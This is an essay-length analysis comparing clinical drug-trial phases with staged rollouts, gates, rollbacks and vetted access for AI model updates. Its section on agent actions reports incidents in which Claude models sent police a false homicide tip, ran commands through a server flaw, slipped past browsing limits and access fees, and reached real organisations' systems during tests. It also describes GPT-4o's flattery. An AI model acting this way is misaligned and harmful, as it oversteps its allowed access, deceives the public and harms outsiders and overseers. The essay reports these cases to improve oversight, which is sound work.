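After laboratory and animal tests, researchers try a new drug on people in up to four phases. The figures below come from *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

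| Phase | Who takes the drug | Length | What researchers want to learn | Share that moves on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Which doses people tolerate, and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Whether the drug seems to work, and its common side effects | About 33% |
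| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether it benefits patients, usually compared with an existing treatment or a placebo, and its rarer side effects | 25–30% |
| IV | Several thousand patients | After approval | Whether it stays safe in wide use | Not applicable |

Together, these rates mean that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase I get through phase III. Two thirds of the drugs that prove tolerable in phase I go no further than phase II, so success at one phase is weak evidence of success at the next. If AI companies published how many candidate updates each of their gates had stopped, outsiders could judge whether the gates really screen updates.

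The developer also needs permission to begin. It sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and study plan, which the agency has 30 days to review. If volunteers would face unreasonable risk, or the application does not explain the risks well enough, the FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial. Holds are rare, and the FDA more often sends comments on how to improve the study.

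### Spacing out the first exposures

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of that dose.

Within minutes their immune systems began releasing a flood of cytokines, proteins that cause inflammation. All six suffered multiple organ failure and went into intensive care, and *Living in LALA land?* records that some had permanent injuries. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) recounts that investigators had dosed the men within a short time, and that the first was already ill when they dosed the sixth. The trial's briefing document had mentioned that the drug might cause this cytokine release.

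The dose was wrong for reasons the animal tests had not revealed, and giving the drug to the men one at a time would not have corrected it. But if the investigators had treated one man and waited a few hours before treating the others, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six.

A company that switches on an update for 1% of its users all at once makes a similar mistake. If it has 500 million users, that is 5 million people, and if the update has a fault, all of them are exposed to it before anyone has seen how it affected the first thousand. Splitting that 1% into steps adds a few days and greatly reduces the number of people a fast, serious fault can reach.

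Spacing by hours doesn't protect against harm that develops slowly. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In an early study, researchers found no sign of liver damage in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients became severely ill after stopping it. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because of liver transplants.

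So the wait between stages has to match how long a harm takes to appear. An hour between small groups is enough to catch a model that starts insulting people, but in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, attachment to a chatbot grew over a month. A rollout needs short gaps at the start to catch faults that appear quickly and at least one long stage to catch harms that develop slowly.

### Rules that carry over to model updates

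Each phase of a drug trial has its own purpose, and good results on one question do not answer another. For example, OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update could show which version people preferred but not which was more honest with them.

Drug researchers also write down before the trial whom they will study, for how long, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Otherwise they could look through the results and pick a measure that had gone well. AI companies have a similar temptation to move their own limits. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's promise not to release a model outside the company if tests showed a "high" risk. A later version of the policy allowed release if safeguards brought the risk down to moderate. The later rule may well be sensible, but a limit provides little protection if the company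 can move it when a model reaches it.

The rules can be set before a model exists. In March 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, then applied them to six models that came out later. A company could likewise write one protocol and reuse it for all its personality updates, which would save time and prevent convenient changes to the rules.

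Many large drug trials have a data monitoring board, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results during the trial. The researchers usually don't know which patients are getting the drug. The board can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm, if it is clearly better than the alternative, or if the trial is unlikely to produce an answer. Its members have not spent years developing the drug, so they are better placed to recognise that it has failed.

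AI companies disagree about how much power outsiders should have over releases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed that government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of advanced models that fail tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment. When a company changes a model's personality, it can give a group outside the launch team the power to stop the rollout without waiting for a law.

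Drug regulation also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulation is strong because it combines required tests with a veto. A company runs the tests properly because it can't sell the drug without them, and it behaves well because it will need the regulator's approval for its next drug too.

For a model update, this means missing evidence should count as a failure. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release gate that works this way for a small model that trains on problems it sets itself. A new version has to pass four checks, and it fails any check that nobody has measured. Its accuracy on the test sets of earlier releases must not fall by more than five percentage points.

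A high total score shouldn't make up for one serious failure. *High Time for Pathology AI* proposes a 100-point scorecard for laboratories that want to adopt AI, in which good marks elsewhere cannot offset an unmet critical requirement. Nobody has yet validated the scorecard.

### Proposals to test AI in phases

The most detailed proposals come from medicine and mostly concern software that helps doctors. Park, Jackson and colleagues, who all worked for IBM, set out five phases, numbered 0 to 4, in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020). Developers start with the data and the algorithm, then have users try the tool in simulated cases and in controlled medical settings. The tool then goes through a randomised trial and, after release, is monitored for declining performance.

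Park and colleagues want the trial to compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, because the tool affects patients only through what doctors do with it. Much of the effect of a chatbot's personality likewise depends on how users respond. Park and colleagues also recommend that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

A staged rollout closely resembles a stepped-wedge trial. In that design, hospitals adopt a tool one after another until all have it, and researchers compare those that have it with those still waiting. A rollout from 1% to 10% to all users becomes a proper trial if the company randomizes the order in which users get the update and decides beforehand what to compare.

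*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2025) postpones any effect on patients for longer. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes the framework's four phases. In the first, the tool works on old records or in "silent mode", where it makes predictions that doctors and patients never see. In the second, it receives live hospital data but typically still runs in the background. Hospitals don't use it widely or compare it with existing care until the third. In the fourth, they continue to monitor the tool and may remove it.

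A chatbot company could run a new model in silent mode, where it answers incoming messages in the background while users see only the old model's replies. This would test the model on more recent requests than a replay would but, like a replay, it wouldn't show how users react to the new model's replies. A drug developer has no equivalent, because a drug has no effect until someone takes it.

A live comparison has to follow the silent one, because even a tool that does well in the background can fail in use. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of a system that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists in a large study of existing data. When clinics in Thailand tried it, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

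Full randomised trials are not always practical for software that changes often. For features built on language models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. This is probably the most realistic way for a chatbot company to follow the example of drug trials.

Proposals for general-purpose AI have focused on government approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based partly on interviews with 20 experts, recommends mandatory approval before a model goes on the market, third-party audits, and powers to have harmful models restricted or withdrawn. In October 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

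In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi rewrote Altman's remarks on "gradual iterative deployment" as an announcement from a drug company that believed people should start taking its unsafe drug now to get a feel for the future. The parody is unfair to OpenAI's practice, since the company tests its models and withholds some of them, but it does show that the phrase itself commits a company to little.

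### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so a trial that takes several years is still useful when it ends. OpenAI, by contrast, launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and withdrew it four months later. A model can become unavailable before even a short study of it is finished. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers could not repeat six failed tests because the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

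Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, conclude that medical AI models should keep learning during testing instead of being frozen, while researchers continuously measure the whole system, including its users and how they work with it. They point out that for more than 30 years, some early drug trials have adjusted patients' treatment as results arrive.

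Measuring the whole system is a good idea, but continuous learning needs a reliable signal. Rosenthal and colleagues list user feedback and A/B tests among the possible signals, both of which misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in some uses, such as surgical robots. For a model's personality, it is safer to freeze the candidate during its rollout and learn from the results when training the next one.

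It can also be hard to tell what counts as a new product. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators deal with an identifiable molecule, whereas companies and their customers can alter an AI system in many ways. If a company tests a personality and then changes a line of the system prompt, the earlier results may no longer apply. The company therefore has to specify the whole configuration in the protocol, and either treat any change during the rollout as a new candidate or give it to a separate, randomly assigned group of users.

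Drug researchers mostly know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, and there are established ways to measure the damage. People use a general chatbot for more purposes than anyone could list, and some of its harms have no agreed measure or probability. Phases II and III of drug trials also have to establish that a drug is effective, but the AI Now Institute (2024) points out that there is no consensus on what it means for an AI system to be effective. A company could at least state what a particular update is supposed to improve.

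Drugs mainly harm the people who take them, but a chatbot can also harm people who never use it. When Grok accused a woman of celebrating children's deaths, the accusation could hurt her whether or not she used Grok. Comparing users of the old and new versions would miss such harm, so a company also needs a way for outsiders to complain and someone to trace each complaint to a version.

Evidence that a model is safe goes out of date sooner when attackers are looking for ways round its safeguards. Park and colleagues compare AI with antibiotics, which need re-evaluation as bacteria become resistant. Ways round a chatbot's safeguards can spread faster than resistance does, because the people who find them can publish them the same day. A pass at 10% is therefore good evidence about ordinary use and much weaker evidence about misuse a month later.

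A company can withdraw a faulty model in about a day, while the fialuridine patients could not get the drug out of their bodies. This difference justifies lighter release requirements where a rollback would undo the fault. The commentary *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an advanced model could hold back progress across the economy, and that large companies can survive an approval process that start-ups can't. These are serious objections to government approval of whole models, but they are much weaker against a company's own tests of a new tone of voice, because users lose little while they wait.

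### Approving a class of changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices also want to update their products more often than a regulator can review them. The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. In its first application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan also includes the methods for developing, validating and introducing those changes, and an assessment of their impact.

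If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. A significant change outside the plan generally still needs its own review. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

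The pharmacy could write a plan like this for its chatbot. It might allow staff to change the length or tone of answers without a full review if, in a replay of past questions, the share of answers that ask about other medicines stays above 28%. The old version's share was 30%, and the 40-word rule would have fallen far short of the limit and gone to a full review. A change from "Hello" to "Good morning" would have passed and gone out after a short canary. (The 28% limit is illustrative.)

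The plan depends on the quality of the original approval. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. If nobody has shown that the first version helps patients, comparing each update with it will not show that either. The device route is therefore a good model for handling repeated changes, but a poor one for deciding whether to release the original product.

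Such a plan also works only for changes whose effects the company can describe beforehand. Training for one trait can alter others, so a retrained personality doesn't qualify, at least the first few times, and needs a full sequence of stages.

### A gate plan for a retrained personality

Suppose a general chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and its developer has retrained it to be warmer and more encouraging. Before testing begins, the developer writes down the expected benefit, such as more users finishing the task they came with. It also chooses four harms to measure: unearned praise, giving in to users who insist on a wrong answer, poor replies to people in distress, and encouraging emotional reliance.

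The company appoints a monitoring group of five people whose pay does not depend on the launch, including an outside clinician. They see the results for each version and can stop the rollout at any time. The launch team prepares the evidence but does not sign off on the rollout.

All group sizes, periods and thresholds in this plan are illustrative, as no source sets them for a general chatbot.

| Stage | Question | Evidence needed to advance | Stop if | Soak period | Who signs |
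| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests and simulation | Are there faults the company can find without users? | All four measures within their margins on replayed and simulated conversations | Any measure is outside its margin or missing | None, but about a week of work | Head of evaluation |
| Staff (500 people) | Are there faults nobody thought to test for? | Written impressions from staff who compared both versions without knowing which was which | Several people report the same problem and nobody has yet measured it | 1 week | Head of safety |
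| Opt-in users (20,000) | What happens in long, repeated conversations? | Reviewers have read every flagged conversation and found no new kind of serious fault | One seriously harmful reply of a kind the old version doesn't give | 2 weeks | Head of safety and the outside clinician |
| 1% (100,000) | Does it do fast, serious harm to ordinary users? | No such harm in flagged conversations, and no excess of serious complaints over the control group | As for opt-in users, or a sudden rise in complaints | 1 week, in three steps | Monitoring group |
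| 10% (1 million) | Is it at least as good as the old version after a month? | The expected benefit, all four measures within their margins, and no worse answers to a survey about loneliness and reliance | A weekly check shows that any measure has exceeded its margin | 4 weeks | Monitoring group, then the head of product |
| Everyone except a random 1% | Do any faults appear only at full scale? | Rare harms no more common than in the group on the old version | A serious harm that earlier stages missed | 2 weeks with rollback ready | Head of product, with the monitoring group's agreement |
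| Later monitoring | Do slow harms develop? | Comparisons with the held-back 1% after three and six months | Users of the new version are doing measurably worse | 6 months | Monitoring group, which reports to the company's board |

The 1% stage follows the lesson of TGN1412 by expanding gradually. The company gives the update to 1,000 people for a day, 10,000 for two days, and the full 100,000 for four. At the rates OpenAI has published, about 150 of the 100,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. That is too few for a reliable comparison, but trained reviewers could read each of those conversations if privacy rules allow. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* recommends the same approach for a chatbot that would obtain patients' consent to treatment, with clinicians checking every conversation at first and later only the difficult ones.

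The margins determine how much evidence the company needs. If 5% of the old version's replies contain unearned praise and the company will accept an increase of at most one percentage point, the non-inferiority formula requires about 5,900 graded replies from each version. If 10% of the old version's replies to people in distress are poor and the margin is two percentage points, it requires about 2,800 from each. Replay can supply both sets of replies before any user talks to the new personality. The 10% stage can then confirm the results with real users, since about 1,500 people in that group would show signs of suicidal planning each week.

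A margin can also let a fault grow over successive updates. If each new personality is allowed to give unearned praise one percentage point more often than the last, ten updates could raise the rate from 5% to 15% without failing a test. Drug researchers use the term "biocreep" for a similar problem, in which each new treatment is only slightly worse than the one before it. The company should measure the margin from a fixed reference version and set an absolute ceiling, say 6%.

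It should be easier to stop the rollout than to advance it. Any member of the monitoring group, or the engineer on duty, can stop it alone, but it can continue only with every required signature. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes deciding at each stage whether to expand, revise or stop. If the company revises the model, the new weights go back to the offline tests, because the earlier results are for a different model.

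Executives may still need to overrule the group, for example if a false alarm has stopped an urgent repair, but they should have to give their reasons in writing to people above them. Anthropic's policy for severe risks has worked similarly. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then had to share it and the evidence with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

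The flattering GPT-4o update would probably have failed the first stage of this plan. If the grader had missed the fault, the plan would have held the update at the staff stage until someone measured what was making testers uneasy. Users' preference for the update would not have helped it pass, because popularity is not one of the criteria.

The stages before full release take about nine weeks. GPT-4o's major updates came about every ten weeks, so a company updating at that pace could follow the plan. A company that retrains its chatbot's personality every month would have to overlap the rollouts or, more sensibly, retrain it less often.

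Later monitoring is the stage a company is most likely to neglect, because by then everyone has the update and the launch team has moved on. Drug companies neglect it even when they have made commitments to a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. The plan therefore needs an automatic penalty that stops any later personality from going beyond 1% of users while a monitoring report is overdue.

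## Which harms does a rollback leave behind?

Under the plan for a retrained personality, the company accepts small risks at each stage because it can bring back the old version. But a rollback only changes what the model does next. It can't retract an answer that someone has acted on, and it has no effect outside the company's systems.

### Advice that people have already followed

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot starts giving the wrong dose in one answer in a thousand, and staff restore the old version after six hours. By then about 100 customers have been told the wrong dose, and some have taken it. The pharmacy needs to warn them, but it can do so only if it recorded which version answered each customer and knows how to reach them. Engineers already need that record to compare a canary with its control group, so it can also serve as a recall list. If only 1% of customers had received the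 update, about one would have been told the wrong dose, and a pharmacist could phone that person.

Encouragement is harder to retract than a number. A flattering chatbot might tell a man for a week that he has overturned modern physics. If he continues the same conversation after the rollback, the restored version will work from earlier messages full of praise it would not have given, and it may treat his discovery as settled. The company could flag the faulty version's conversations and tell the restored version not to rely on them. The shift would need to be gentle, because a sudden switch from admiration to doubt could hurt him if he has already left his job.

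A recall list also misses anyone who never used the product, such as the woman whom Grok falsely accused.

### Actions that an agent has taken

An agent can do harm without anyone following its advice. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, signing up or logging in to sites, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but its instructions did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the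 page gave no description.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, and called the delay unacceptable.

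Luck prevented the harm here. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for someone who didn't exist, and no change to the model would have given them back that time.

In this episode Anthropic was testing a model that was already on sale, so it was not a failed release. It is still relevant to releasing models and fixing them later, because that approach relies on people to complain. The people an agent affects may not know that anything has happened, let alone that an AI company is responsible.

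Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data without the required fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of this can be repaired, since a company can pay a fee late. But if an agent has run commands on someone else's server, the owner may have to inspect the machine to be sure nothing has changed.

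Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents or transcripts it reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how often such cases occur.

Even the developer can take months to find out what its agents did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts that staff came across only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to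 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar experience with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The institute asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because of the test conditions, this rate is a poor guide to what would happen with ordinary customers. But the incident suggests that even a small trial can do outside damage if the agent has enough freedom.

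For agents, a company should therefore expand what the model may do in stages, as well as how many people can use it. *Staged release* gives the example of a model that launches without plugins (add-on tools). If the pharmacy wants its chatbot to reorder prescriptions, the chatbot could at first fill in each order and leave a pharmacist to send it. Later it could send orders itself after an hour's delay, during which the customer or a pharmacist can cancel. The chatbot would send orders immediately only after that had gone well.

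The software around the model should enforce these limits. Anthropic had given Haiku a list of prohibitions, but the list didn't cover the false tip. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo reports that the tools blocked all the cases Anthropic had described, which is encouraging, although Anthropic already knew about those cases.

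### Knowledge and tools that a misuser keeps

If a criminal uses a new model to write a program that breaks into hospital networks, the company can close the account and withdraw the model, but the criminal still has the program. A rollback helps only if the work is unfinished and the criminal needs the model for the remaining steps.

How long the danger lasts depends on the subject. A hacking tool loses much of its value once defenders fix the weakness it exploits, but instructions for making a biological weapon don't become obsolete in that way.

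A company can't take back a dangerous answer, so its best chance to prevent the harm is when the request arrives. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. He also says that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Such safeguards do burden legitimate researchers, but a company can apologise to a biologist and unblock the request. This justifies a filter with many false alarms on a few subjects, but not across the whole product.

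### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible kind of release. Anyone can copy the file, run it without supervision and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one will keep it. A percentage rollout is also impossible, because one person who downloads the file can pass it to everyone else. OpenAI could stage the release of GPT-2 only by publishing smaller versions first.

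A comment on *Staged release* argues that staging implies not publishing the weights immediately. A company can offer the model through an API for some months, watch how people misuse it, and then decide whether to release them. This evidence is limited because API users face filters and account bans that disappear once the weights are public. Before publishing, the company also has to test what the model can do without its safeguards.

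Published weights do have one advantage for users, which is that nobody can take the model away from them.

### When the withdrawal does the harm

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some of them grieving for a model they had treated as a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers.

The reversal made sense as a response to distress, but it also brought back a fault, since GPT-4o was much more flattering than GPT-5. Some people probably wanted it back because it flattered them.

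OpenAI has continued to retire models quickly. On 14 October 2026 it removed GPT-5.5 from all ChatGPT plans and from Codex, its programming tool, less than six months after launch and with no option to keep it. Some of the harm was practical, since anyone who had built an automated process around the model had to move it to another, possibly at a higher cost. GPT-5.6 is due to follow on 23 December, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Blake quotes users who called the change "painful".

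Complaints on social media can't show how many people a retirement hurts, because contented users rarely post. As a rough guide, OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million people a week show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If one in a hundred of them is attached to the retired model, about 12,000 people lose it on the same day.

This doesn't mean companies should keep every version forever. Each old model takes up computing capacity, and somebody has to keep its safeguards up to date. Otherwise, someone whose harmful request the new model refuses can go back to the old one. A model that encourages dependence may also do more harm the longer people use it.

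A reasonable compromise is to treat retirement as another model update and carry it out in stages. The company would first stop offering the old version to new users, then announce a retirement date and let existing users try the replacement while they can still return. As people moved, it would watch for signs of distress and slow down if it saw any. Twenty-nine days passed between Blake's report on GPT-5.6 and the retirement date. That is enough time to rebuild a piece of software, but it may be too little for someone who has confided in a model every night.

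The company also has its own reasons to keep the old version running until the replacement has been in use long enough to show slow harms. It needs the old version for a comparison group and has nothing else to roll back to. In the plan for a retrained personality, that means keeping the old version for at least six months. If a version has a serious fault, however, the company should withdraw it at once and offer help to the people who relied on it.

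### Why a random 1% is the wrong first stage for misuse

A random canary limits the harm from most faults because that harm grows with the number of users. It protects less against serious misuse, because one capable person with the right model could harm thousands of people who have never used it.

Suppose k people among a company's users are able and willing to do serious harm with a new model. If the company gives it to a random share f of users, the chance that at least one of them gets it is

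**P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

A 1% canary has about a 10% chance of reaching at least one person who would misuse the update if the service has 10 such people, 63% if it has 100, and 95% if it has 300. In a service with 500 million users, 300 people would be fewer than one in a million. A misuser can also raise their chance of getting the update by opening more accounts. If the company assigns the update by account number, someone with 300 accounts has the same 95% chance.

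If very few users are dangerous, the canary reduces the risk while it lasts. But it will probably not reveal the danger, because misusers hide their activity and the damage may appear months later in another country. This makes d close to zero in the expected-harm formula. The company sees no sign of harm and releases the model to everyone, so the canary has only delayed the danger by a week.

Releasing an update to a random 1% of users also misses the chance to help defenders, because it gives them no head start over attackers. Many abilities that are useful to attackers are also useful for protection. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help the owner fix them first, but only if the owner gets it before the attacker does.

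With vetted access, the company chooses users instead of drawing them at random. It checks who the applicants are and what they want the model for, sets limits on its use, and monitors what they do. *Staged release* suggests that the company admit people it can't vet only in numbers small enough to monitor closely, and that it actually monitor them. A 1% canary of several million people is far too large for this, since ten reviewers who each read 200 conversations a day could read only 2,000 a day in total.

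### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin reports that until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said the wait had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead. He also argued that it had helped many companies prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

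That benefit is plausible but temporary, because restricting one company's model protects people only until somebody else releases a similar one. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore have to use the interval to fix such flaws.

OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 was much shorter. On 26 June 2026, it offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government, which had recently asked companies to submit new models for voluntary review. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would be approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview and expected a wider release within weeks. GPT-5.6 became generally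 available on 9 July (Hunt, 2026, *OpenAI moves GPT-5.6 to general availability amid Chatgpt Outage price race*).

Thirteen days may be enough for a skilled team to find weaknesses using a new model, but large organisations often need longer to repair them. Before the preview had produced any results, OpenAI had also told the public to expect a wider release within weeks. Such an expectation makes it harder to stop if the results are bad.

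Anthropic has since made a release conditional instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

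The release pause is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says that delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The release pause should last until the filters are good enough, however long that takes. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic keeps to it only if they know the standard and how the filters score against it.

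### What vetting costs

Vetted access is unequal by design. A bank with a large security team can pass the checks easily, while a small hospital with the same vulnerable software may never hear about the programme. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own preview of GPT-5.6, saying that government-controlled access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying this, but it is right about defenders.

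Whoever draws up the list can also use it to reward friends. A company may favour its largest customers, and a government may favour firms that support it or exclude foreign ones. Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a fixed date for reviewing the restriction would make favouritism easier to spot, but wouldn't remove it, because judging who is trustworthy always involves some discretion.

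Vetting an organisation does not vet the people in it. If a company approves 50 organisations and each gives the model to 1,000 employees, 50,000 people have it, and the company has probably checked very few of them. Someone could also steal an account. Approved partners should therefore name their users, and the company should monitor those users as it would strangers.

Restricting only the dangerous uses, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, reduces the inequality because almost everyone can have the model on the first day. This requires filters that reliably distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Without them, the company has to hold back the whole model, as Anthropic had to in November.

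A vetted group is also a poor guide to ordinary harms because most of its members are professionals with a particular job to do. The table compares what a company can learn from each kind of first stage.

| Question | Random 1% of users | Vetted group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can an expert do something dangerous with the model? | Poor, since those who succeed won't report it | Good, if the company asks experts to try |
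| Does a misuse filter block legitimate specialist work? | Weak, since few users do such work | Good |
| Does the model flatter people or make them dependent? | Good, if someone measures it for long enough | Poor |
| How does it respond to teenagers or people in crisis? | Good, but it exposes them to an unproven model | Almost nothing |
| Does the service fail under heavy load? | Fair | Poor |

A new flagship model therefore needs both kinds of stage, with the vetted one first. Once the misuse safeguards are good enough for users it hasn't vetted, the company can start again with a small random group and look for ordinary faults. The weeks spent with vetted partners don't count towards that group's soak period, because a security engineer who has used a model every day for four months may know how well it finds software flaws but not how it talks to a lonely sixteen-year-old.

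## Who may decide that users bear the risk?

People who apply for vetted access know they are getting an unproven model and have agreed to the terms. In a random canary, the company decides for users that they will bear the risks of a test, and they usually don't know it is under way.

### Consent to a test

The best-known dispute over this kind of decision concerns a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. It showed some of them fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used roughly one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The effect was tiny, but the study caused an outcry. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and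 the journal later published an expression of concern about that.

Volunteers in a drug trial learn the risks beforehand and can leave at any time. The users in Facebook's experiment had neither protection, and most people who get a chatbot update in a canary release also lack both. So when a company tries a warmer chatbot personality on 1% of its users, critics see an experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

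Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, and her colleagues reply that if the company had simply given the new personality to everyone, nobody would have called it an experiment, although more people would have borne the same risk and the company would have learned less. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people really judge the two cases so differently. Across 16 studies, described in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, 5,873 participants read about a leader trying to achieve some goal. In one story, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections from catheters and could print safety steps on doctors' badges or on posters. Each participant read one of three endings, chosen at random: the leader gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or ran an A/B test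 to find out which was better. Participants then rated how appropriate the decision was.

People often rated an A/B test of two policies as inappropriate even when they found both policies acceptable. Some seemed to believe that a leader needs consent to impose a policy on half of a group but not on all of it. Others seemed to assume that experts already know what works. Neither belief fully explained the results.

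Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) challenged the analysis in *Experimentation Aversion*. Suppose 20% of people object to policy A and a different 20% object to policy B. An A/B test includes both policies, so 40% may object to the test without anyone minding the experiment itself. They tested seven of the original paper's nine scenarios, and the aversion disappeared in all seven when they corrected for this.

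Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* with five preregistered studies in which each participant judged both policies and the experiment comparing them. They still found people who approved of both policies but objected to the experiment. So the aversion seems to be real, though probably less common than the 2019 results suggested.

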